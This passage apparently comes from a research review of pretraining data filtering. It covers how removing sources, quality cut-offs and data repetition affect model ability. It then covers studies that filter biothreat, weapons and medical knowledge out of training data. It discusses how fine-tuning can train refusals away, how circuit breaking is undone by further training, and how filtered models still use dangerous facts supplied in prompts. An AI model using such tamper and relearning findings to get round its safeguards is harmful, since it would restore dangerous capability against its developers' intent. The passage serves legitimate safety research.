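The last row covers adult pages, which nearly every developer tries to remove. The method gave them no value for MMLU's exam questions but recommended two and a half times their natural share for HellaSwag. This is weak evidence, since it comes from very small models and a topic that makes up 1% of the corpus, and Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise. The rows for health, history, and crime and law matter more for source-level filtering, because a crude classifier tends to flag sites on these subjects by mistake, and the method recommended more than the natural share of all three for MMLU.

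The larger models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens. Across nine tests, a random sample of the corpus gave an average score of 51.6. A topic mixture tuned to both target tests gave 53.7, and tuning topics and formats together gave 54.6. FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter that scores pages for educational value, gave slightly less, at 54.2. The topic mixture tuned to MMLU alone raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 32.3 but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 52.7.

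A filter that judges pages one at a time also changes the mixture of topics and formats, even if its developer doesn't intend it to. FineWeb-Edu cut entertainment to about a fifth of its natural share and more than quadrupled the share of encyclopedia-style articles. Wettig and colleagues copied FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category, which produced 84% of the filter's average gain. The same method produced only 35% of the gain from the classifier used to build the DCLM-Baseline corpus, so that classifier's gain came mostly from choosing better pages within each category.

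A source-level threshold would also shift these proportions, because websites specialise. However, the study reweighted broad categories and did not remove whole websites, so it indicates which abilities are at risk but not how large the loss would be.

Wettig and colleagues also describe a method by Tristan Thrush, Christopher Potts and Tatsunori Hashimoto that uses 90 existing open models to rank almost 10,000 actual web domains. For each domain, it checks whether the models that predict the domain's text well also score well on tests. A developer could use such a ranking to spot useful sites just above a threshold. But the ranking is based only on correlation, and strong models may predict a site's text well because they are strong, without having learned anything important from that site.

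### Removing broad sources

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested the effect of removing groups of sources from the Pile, a corpus built from 22 named collections. The study sorted the collections into nine groups, then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and nine more with a different group missing from each. It fine-tuned every model in the same way on question answering and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

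The standard run had 88,064 steps, each with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens in total. The models therefore trained on the same number of tokens, and other text replaced whatever was missing.

| Group removed | Share of corpus | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Social (chat logs, emails, subtitles) | 1% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
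| OpenWeb (pages linked from popular Reddit posts) | 7% | −1.4% |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6% |
| Academic | 13% | +0.2% |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2% |
| Code and maths | 19% | −0.1% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |

The amount of text removed is a poor predictor of how much general ability falls. Code and maths made up almost a fifth of the corpus, yet removing them barely changed the average score, partly because few of the questions needed either. Books made up only 7%, but removing them lowered the average far more. The researchers attribute this to books and general web pages covering a wide range of subjects, which helps with many kinds of question. Even on academic questions, removing Common Crawl lowered the score by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised it by 2.2%.

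Some of these numbers must be noise, because the researchers could afford only one run per removal. For example, removing Wikipedia seemed to improve performance on one category of questions by 7.2%, which is hard to explain except as noise. Differences of around 1% in the average are probably meaningless, but the losses from removing books and Common Crawl are large and show up in most categories.

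Books also had the most profane and sexual text of the nine groups. A developer who treated each group as a source and applied a flagged-share threshold would therefore have dropped one of the most useful groups early. Real thresholds act on websites, which are much smaller, so they could cause a similar loss only by removing most of a whole kind of text, such as fiction or forum discussion.

### Removing websites that opted out

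*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, the study of publisher opt-outs, is the closest test of removing actual websites. It compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The first was trained on data from all of FineWeb-Edu, the corpus made with the educational filter, and the second on data from a version that left out sites that had opted out by January 2025, which made it 8% smaller.

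Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on every site averaged 42.5 and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8. The second model's lead comes from WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5 and the first scored 52.2. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so guessing scores about 50%. On the other nine tests, the first model averaged 41.4 and the second averaged 41.1. Both gaps are too small to mean much.

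The researchers then trained a third model on data that also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed another 4% of the tokens. Its average score was 42.6. It did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where news should matter most.

So little changed for at least three reasons. The opted-out sites resembled the sites that stayed, so the mix of topics and formats hardly changed, apart from somewhat less news and science and somewhat more personal blogging. Copies of the removed text also remained on other sites, so the proportion of documents sharing a long passage with the New York Times website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Finally, the corpus still held trillions of tokens without the opted-out sites, so a training run of 100 billion tokens could replace all the removed pages with new ones.

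The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool a model. Adding nine medical sites back late in a training run of 1.7 trillion tokens raised the score on one set of biomedical questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on another, covering public health and science, from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news sites or maths and science sites had no consistent effect.

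These results apply to source-level thresholds better than the removals from the Pile do, because they come from removing whole websites. They suggest that a developer can drop several percent of a large corpus this way without measurable harm to general ability, as long as similar sites remain. But a content threshold selects sites by what they contain, so it is more likely than an opt-out to remove most of the text on a subject. The models were also small, and a larger one might have learned more from the missing sites.

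Cutting news has little effect on test scores in other studies too. The mixtures that Wettig and colleagues found for MMLU and HellaSwag both contained less news than the corpus. But these tests have few questions about particular events, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of events without scoring much lower.

### Strict filters when text is plentiful

Many experiments have found that removing individual documents below a quality cut-off improves a model's general ability. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested four such cut-offs on C4, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the corpus improved the model's average score on questions by 2.5% compared with training on the full corpus. Stricter cut-offs helped less, but even the strictest, which kept 46% of the text, improved the score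 by 0.7%.

Two of these runs each kept 73% of the text. Removing low-scoring documents raised average performance by 1.2%, while removing the highest-scoring ones lowered it by 3.1%. Which text a filter removes can therefore matter more than how much it removes. But performance on questions about books fell at every filtering cut-off, by up to 6.7%, even though the classifier gave higher scores to text that resembles books.

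Data pruning means training on a selected part of the data. The usual goal is a subset that works as well as the full corpus, as the 46% did here. The selection has to be good, because pruning experiments have found that repeating well-chosen text can beat training once on a larger amount, while repeating randomly chosen text makes the model worse.

Filtering by a single quality score can also discard text that would improve some abilities. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) divided a large web corpus into 200 quality levels and looked for useful pages below the top level. One filter kept only pages whose information doesn't go out of date, such as explanations of scientific laws or how-to guides. Models trained on text that passed this filter from the nine levels below the top did better at maths and coding than models trained on unfiltered top-level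 text.

The strictest filters were best for numerical reasoning and coding, while broader ones preserved more factual knowledge. Keeping only pages that were not tied to any place or culture improved maths and coding but slightly worsened results on MMLU, which includes law, social science and regional history. Varshney and colleagues measured the probability their models gave to correct answers, in runs of up to 57 billion tokens, and applied every filter to single documents. A source-level threshold that removed many local news sites or community forums might also reduce factual breadth, but nobody has tested this.

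### Repeating filtered text

Strict filters become a problem when they leave too little text to train on. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. That is already less than a trillion-parameter model needs under the standard rule for sizing training runs.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a developer short of filtered text should loosen the filter or repeat the text. It compared up to ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with a single pass through RefinedWeb, the larger and more loosely filtered collection from which DCLM-Baseline was selected. RefinedWeb was about ten times the size, so both options gave the model the same amount of training. Repeating the stricter set could produce the better model across several orders of magnitude of compute, the total calculation used in training.

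The result depended on changes to the training recipe, including more training tokens per parameter and a different weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and makes it harder for the model to memorise text word for word. Without such changes, a model learns less from each repetition.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* also reports experiments on repeating individual documents. Pages with many copies on the web tended to be better than average, and choosing how often each page appears gave better datasets than treating all pages alike. Similarly, a developer unsure about a site just above the filtering threshold could give it a lower weight instead of dropping it. This would make the effect of crossing the threshold less abrupt for large sites, though the model would still see some of the unwanted text.

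Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering will stay important as models grow. Their experiments show that cutting the amount of text tenfold need not hurt performance if the best tenth is kept. A toxicity threshold may not keep the best text, because flagged pages can be well written and informative. Evidence on toxicity filters is mixed. In 2024, the Dolma team found that a strict toxicity cut-off produced a better 1.2-billion-parameter model than a loose one, but in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, stricter toxicity filters generally lowered scores on ordinary questions.

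### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They made five filtered versions of a random, almost uncleaned sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. One reproduced RefinedWeb, and the strictest reproduced DCLM-Baseline.

| Filter | Share of pool kept | Tokens left (approximate) |
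|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| Contains common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, in runs that ranged from short ones to ones that repeated the text many times. They then measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, on three cleaner collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbook-style writing. This test text was much more like the filtered versions than like raw web pages, so the choice of tests gave the unfiltered pool no advantage.

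With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results of the six pools. For the smallest model, it never caught up with the four more loosely filtered pools. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool did better than all five filtered pools once training went on long enough, and this happened sooner for larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the largest model trained on the unfiltered pool.

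Mohri and colleagues increased DCLM-Baseline from 14 million tokens to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and the unfiltered pool still performed better. The small number of tokens was therefore not the only reason DCLM-Baseline had performed worse.

One experiment shuffled the words within extra web pages and added up to eight times as much of this text as the original pool contained. The smallest model did worse with the shuffled text. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled text overtook the model trained without it after about 11 billion tokens, except for the one with the most shuffled text, which had not caught up by the end of training. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that.

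### Why larger models tolerate poor text

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text with parts of its network that do not interfere with the rest, while a small model has no room to do so. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that must learn several tasks at once. Suppose the tasks together contain ρ independent patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, and the model has room for only r of them. The lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

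σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ

Adding junk to the training data takes nothing away from a model with enough capacity to learn every pattern. A smaller model will fail to learn the weakest patterns, and these may be useful ones if the junk contains stronger patterns.

This argument assumes that the inputs for different tasks are easy to tell apart. Random strings are easy to tell apart from normal prose, but a false statement in the style of an encyclopedia is not. For such cases, a second calculation applies. Take all the training examples relevant to a question, and suppose a share p of them supports the right answer. A filter keeps a proportion c of those and a proportion d of the wrong ones. The share of right ones afterwards is

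p′ = cp / (cp + d(1 − p))

Filtering helps only if it removes wrong examples at a higher rate than right ones, and it cannot help much if nearly all the examples are already right. To estimate the share of right examples, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, for instance, an average of 2.80 documents per question were supporting and 0.23 were contradicting, which puts the share at about 92%. The check was brief and covered only four subjects.

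The same formula can apply to dropping a site. If a health forum repeats myths as often as it corrects them, dropping it changes p very little but leaves the model fewer examples to learn the answer from.

### The forecast and its limits

Real training runs use far more than 670 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the unfiltered pool to beat the best RefinedWeb result at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. With the largest pool, a model with 80 million parameters never beat the best RefinedWeb result.

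They used these results to predict how much compute it would take for training on a pool of 240 trillion tokens, containing all of Common Crawl before 2023, to beat training on its RefinedWeb-filtered version. The answer was about 10³⁰ operations, whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite as the best estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times the amount projected by 2030 in an existing forecast.

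Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so at 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and would read the entire pool around 40 times. If it read the pool four times, it would have about 170 trillion parameters. The forecast also extrapolates a trend measured over a 15-fold range of pool sizes by another factor of 24,000. It is therefore better evidence that strict filters lose their advantage as compute grows than of when that will happen.

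The experiments have other limits. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss. They also ran three easy question-answering tests, where the trends were roughly the same but much noisier. They did no post-training and tested only one type of network. Their small random samples contained few duplicates, whereas the full Common Crawl has many, and the text predates the spread of AI-written pages.

The experiments in which models trained on filtered data did worse than models trained on an unfiltered pool did not test safety, including whether the unfiltered models produced more toxic text, knew more about dangerous subjects or behaved differently. The filters tested remove foreign languages, repetitive pages and poor writing, so this result is weak evidence about filters aimed at harmful text. Training on everything can make a model better at predicting text while also teaching it things its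 developer would rather it had not learned.

### Compute, model size and the supply of text

These findings are consistent once you account for each experiment's training budget and supply of text. If a strict filter leaves more tokens than the training run needs, the model never has to repeat a page, so every poor page it reads takes the place of a better one. Wettig and colleagues were in this position when they chose 29 billion tokens from 200 billion, and strict filters did well.

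If the amount of text used in training (T) is several times larger than the amount the filter kept (S), the model has to repeat the kept text. It learns less from each repetition, but for a while it still learns more than it would from new text of lower quality. Fang and colleagues found this at up to ten passes. When T is larger still and the model is big enough, it has learned nearly everything it can from the kept text, and only the removed text offers anything new. Mohri and colleagues studied this situation.

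Two findings still seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes through filtered text could outperform one pass through a pool ten times larger. But in Mohri and colleagues' smallest experiment, about one pass through the pool was enough to outperform any number of passes through a RefinedWeb version about an eighth of its size.

The size of the model relative to the data explains most of this. That RefinedWeb version had only 87 million tokens, so a model with a billion parameters could memorise the text long before it had learned much about language in general. With a pool of 10 billion tokens, the same model needed about ten passes before the pool gave better results than RefinedWeb. After a single pass, the best RefinedWeb result was still better, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. The pools also differed, because the larger collection in Fang and colleagues' comparison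 was RefinedWeb itself, and filtering had already removed most of the raw crawl from it.

A developer can use the same reasoning to estimate how a source-level threshold would affect general ability. If a corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the training run needs only 5 trillion, a threshold that removes a third of the corpus forces no repetition, and general ability should suffer only if the removed sites were better or more varied than the rest. If the run needs 40 trillion, it would pass over the full corpus four times. A threshold that removes 5% raises that to 4.2 passes, and one that removes a third raises it to six. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes, so the deeper cut would probably reduce general ability, and probably more in a large model than in a small one.

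This estimate assumes that the removed sites are of average value. Quality filters do better than the estimate because they remove text that is worse than average. A threshold that removes adult spam might also do better, but one that removes medical sites, war reporting and fiction would do worse. Before choosing a threshold, a developer could use a quality classifier to compare the sites it would remove with the rest of the corpus.

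## Removing one subject and testing whether the knowledge is gone

A filter can change what a model knows about one subject while leaving its general test scores unchanged, which is the aim when the subject is dangerous. Several research groups have trained models from scratch without text on a chosen subject, then tested what the models still knew about it. The main studies removed documents or tokens rather than whole sources, so they show what happens when a filter catches most of a subject wherever it appears.

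### A model trained without biothreat text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon from the training data. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. Doing so won't expose the dangerous facts if the model never learned them.

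The knowledge test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on virology, genetics and related subjects. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, used in an annealing stage, were half web text and half mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material.

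The filter started from papers that experts had labelled as belonging to the subject. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, and a second pass dropped terms unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. That left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of them.

The "strong filter" deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" did the same during pretraining, but during annealing a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and deleted only about half of them, or 4.96% of all annealing documents. The researchers replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. All the filtered models trained on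 the full 550 billion tokens, which meant repeating a little text.

The blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, but a language model judged only around 11% of a sample of about 75,000 flagged web pages to be about biothreats. The classifier also had a very low cut-off, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, it removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed just 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

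The scores below are percentages. On the two biothreat tests, guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Biothreat questions, choices shown | Biothreat questions, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

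With the answer choices hidden, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing. General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 54.1 and the unfiltered model scored 47.1. That gap shouldn't be credited to the filter, because the test seems to be sensitive to small changes in training. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers briefly trained two of the models on exam questions.

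EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a summary by the research group that led the project, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. The scores support this for general ability, since the blocklist deleted a great deal of harmless text without lowering them much. But these scores are averages, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of a harmless subject such as hospital hygiene without visibly changing them.

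### Telling missing knowledge from hidden knowledge

A model can score low because it lacks the facts, because the test doesn't bring out knowledge it has, or because it struggles with the test format. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows, since it may guess well.

Many WMDP-Bio questions can be guessed from the answer choices alone. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. On those 405, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the filtered models scored 49% to 57%, far above chance for models that were supposed to know little about the subject. The researchers therefore used only the other 868 questions for multiple-choice tests.

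In the stricter test, the researchers give the model the question without the answer choices and calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrected for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. Since the model never sees the answers side by side, it cannot rule out the odd one or look for the one that sounds most like an exam answer. This test uses the 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options.

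Filtered models scored about ten points above chance when the prompt listed the answer choices and fell to chance when it did not. Some of those ten points probably come from general biology knowledge and skill at eliminating wrong answers. A failed experiment supports this reading. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biothreat papers with false information and trained filtered models on the result, hoping to reduce their biothreat knowledge further, but scores often rose. False papers can't have taught the right answers, so the models had presumably become better at handling questions that sounded like biology.

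The researchers also checked whether filtering had lowered scores by leaving models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the biothreat questions. The gap between them stayed at ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause it.

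#### Examples in the prompt

A model that has the relevant knowledge may need only a cue to use it. O'Brien and colleagues showed the models 16 solved questions on the subject before each new one. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model, and the examples helped them least when the answer choices were hidden.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method is used after pretraining to suppress knowledge a model has already acquired, by scrambling its internal processing of text on a chosen subject. When the answer choices were shown, the circuit-broken model did worse on the biothreat questions than the filtered models, with or without examples, so it would have seemed to know less if judged by its answers alone.

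#### Further training

More training distinguishes suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. A little training can disable the suppression even when the training text has nothing to do with the subject, but unrelated text can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

O'Brien and colleagues first trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its biothreat knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the study's best evidence that the filtered models lacked the facts, because the articles could hardly have taught the subject.

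They then trained the models on the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of the papers that experts had labelled. The circuit-broken model soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models improved too, but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier studies of this kind had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer.

A rising score is harder to interpret in this second test, because the model may be recovering old knowledge or learning the material for the first time. The labelled papers include the ones the test questions were based on, so even a model with no prior knowledge of the subject was likely to improve somewhat. The slow, incomplete rise looks more like learning, whereas a sudden jump would have suggested hidden knowledge.

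It is weaker evidence of how safe such a model is. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, and that someone who can run a hundred steps of training can usually run many thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP tests and datasets, which cover other subjects as well as biology, cost over $200,000.

#### Facts supplied in the prompt

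In the last test, the researchers checked whether filtered models could use the removed facts when given them in the prompt. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biothreat papers. Filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

So filtering removed facts but left the models able to read about them and reason from them. A filtered model with a search tool could look up much of what it had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the models were trained further and then given the abstracts along with the questions.

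O'Brien (2026) later wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and worries that the 2025 paper was too optimistic. In 2025, O'Brien argued that a model reading dangerous text from a search tool gave an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could read the same text directly. Working with AI agents that automate whole experiments changed O'Brien's mind.

### Anthropic's smaller reduction

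Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removed every one above a cut-off. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents without the filtered one repeating any.

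At a cut-off of 0.939, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct only if one counts from the 25% that guessing would give:

remaining knowledge = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so an error of half a point in either score changes the result by several percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and maths results were noisy. Overly strict filtering did the most damage to knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed text.

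This reduction is smaller than the fall to chance in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two teams measured it differently. By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of 84% with the answer choices hidden and 50% with them shown. On all 1,273 questions, including those that models can guess, the reduction is 42%. Chen and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions from the wider WMDP set, so guessable questions probably make their filter's effect look smaller too. They didn't test how their models respond to further training or to being supplied with the facts.

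Chen and colleagues tested each classifier on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A large model following written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it as a second check on documents the small one had flagged. Models trained on the filtered corpus had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained with no filter at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages were too unlike the artificial test documents. A developer who chose a classifier by its F1 score alone could have ended up with a filter that failed to reduce the model's knowledge of weapons.

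### Removing medicine word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Their models were too small to know much about weapons, so they removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology and disease, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages.

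Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling pages, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford started from an existing language model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into thousands of features, each with a rough description such as "references to health". They picked 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that all of "insert the catheter" could count as medical, not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the corpus.

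Token filtering was done in two ways. In masking, the model could read a medical token but was not trained to predict it. In removal, a neutral marker also replaced the token, so the model never saw it. Document filtering deleted every page that a separate classifier judged to be medical.

#### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a loss of efficiency, which they calculate in four steps:

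1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical papers against training compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, so loss L depends on compute C roughly as L = kC^(−α), where k and α are constants.
2. Train a filtered model with compute C_f and measure its loss on the same papers.
3. Find the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have that loss.
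4. Divide C_f by C_b to get the slowdown.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. With less than 1/7,000 of the compute, an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as the token-filtered one.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 5.5 (√30) times smaller. By this estimate, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in their stated range had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the straight line past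 the models used to fit it. It is safer to read it as "thousands" than as a precise figure.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but unfiltered models improved faster with size.

#### Questions and free answers

Loss is a flawed measure here because masking directly stops the model from training to predict medical tokens, so Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They matched the unfiltered model on other subjects, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

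Free-form answers to common health questions showed the same loss more vividly. One token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, answered that a cold is a lack of heat. The document-filtered model usually stayed closer to the subject, but described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare condition in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. A language model graded the answers and marked the token-filtered models correct less often than the unfiltered model, by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering reduced the share of correct answers by less.

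#### Why the unit matters

Using models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied how strict each filter was, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When a document filter and a token filter worsened prediction of medical text equally, the token filter worsened prediction of biology text less.

The spread of medical text across documents explains this. About 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than 10% medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a little medical text, perhaps a sentence about an illness in a biography. A document filter has to either delete such a document whole or keep the medical sentence. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so it removed roughly as much other text as medical text and still missed the medical text scattered across the other documents.

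The timing of filtering also mattered. When Rathi and Radford filtered tokens only after the first 40% of a run, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. Filtering only late in training, such as in midtraining, would let a model keep much of what it had already learned.

### How fast the subject comes back

Rathi and Radford separately tested how much training it takes to teach the filtered models medicine, which the 7,000-fold slowdown does not measure. They trained their models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase a subject after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one to catch up, while the token-masked model needed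 3 times as many and the token-removed model 13 times as many.

The result for document filtering is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times longer than models with post-training defences. The two studies used different subjects, defences and model sizes, but the measure of recovery may matter most. O'Brien and colleagues tested recovery with questions about the facts, while Rathi and Radford counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers well enough. A model can get much closer to that threshold by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, without learning many facts.

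Other recent work suggests that filtering alone leaves a model quite able to learn the subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the pretraining text and, during the same run, regularly trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to reach an unfiltered model's loss as a model trained with filtering alone.

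*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little further training could undo filtering. Its models learn from protein sequences, so the finding may not carry over to models trained on prose. The finding does show that the durability in *Deep Ignorance* is not a general property of filtered models.

### When a filter only halves the text

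OpenAI's results were less encouraging. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, the company filtered hazardous biology out of the open-weight model's training data, reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the developers also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose developers had not halved the biology text in its training data. The two models did about equally well on general tests, so if halving the biology text had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology. The researchers first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals couldn't be mistaken for ignorance. They found that gpt-oss did as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

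O'Brien calls this a negative result and finds it hard to reconcile with the positive ones. Differences in how much text was left explain much of the conflict. If a fact appears in hundreds of papers, many of them remain after a random half is removed. *Deep Ignorance* used a blocklist meant to remove every document on its subject, and it caught about 98% of those in its test set. The OpenAI comparison was also much less controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini were separate products and not a matched pair. It can't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters and is weak evidence against thorough filtering, though it is a good reason to doubt partial filtering.

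Wallace and colleagues draw the reassuring inference that if halving the biology text had so little effect, someone who trained gpt-oss on more biology might not gain much either.

### From pages to whole sources

A source-level rule will usually leave more of a subject behind than these filters did. In the invented corpus used earlier, a 10% threshold removed 30% of the unwanted documents and a 3% threshold removed 90%. If biothreat text were spread in the same way, these thresholds would leave between 10% and 70% of it, compared with about 2% for the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*. Removing only 30% would be a smaller cut than OpenAI's halving, which had no visible effect. A source-level threshold is therefore unlikely to remove knowledge of a subject unless most of the text on it is in specialised sources.

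Source-level filtering may be able to remove subjects that are concentrated in a few kinds of sources. Detailed laboratory methods probably appear mostly in journals and on specialist sites, while basic medicine appears nearly everywhere. Rathi and Radford found at least one medical token in about 77% of their documents, so no choice of websites to exclude could remove the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even thorough filtering works only for precise facts and not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

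The flag would also have to be much more precise than the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, which flagged 8.42% of all pretraining documents. A source-level threshold of 10% would be barely above that average, so it would remove many ordinary sites, including news sites that covered the pandemic heavily. With the stricter definition, which flagged 0.94% of documents, the same threshold would remove only sites whose share of flagged documents was more than ten times the average.

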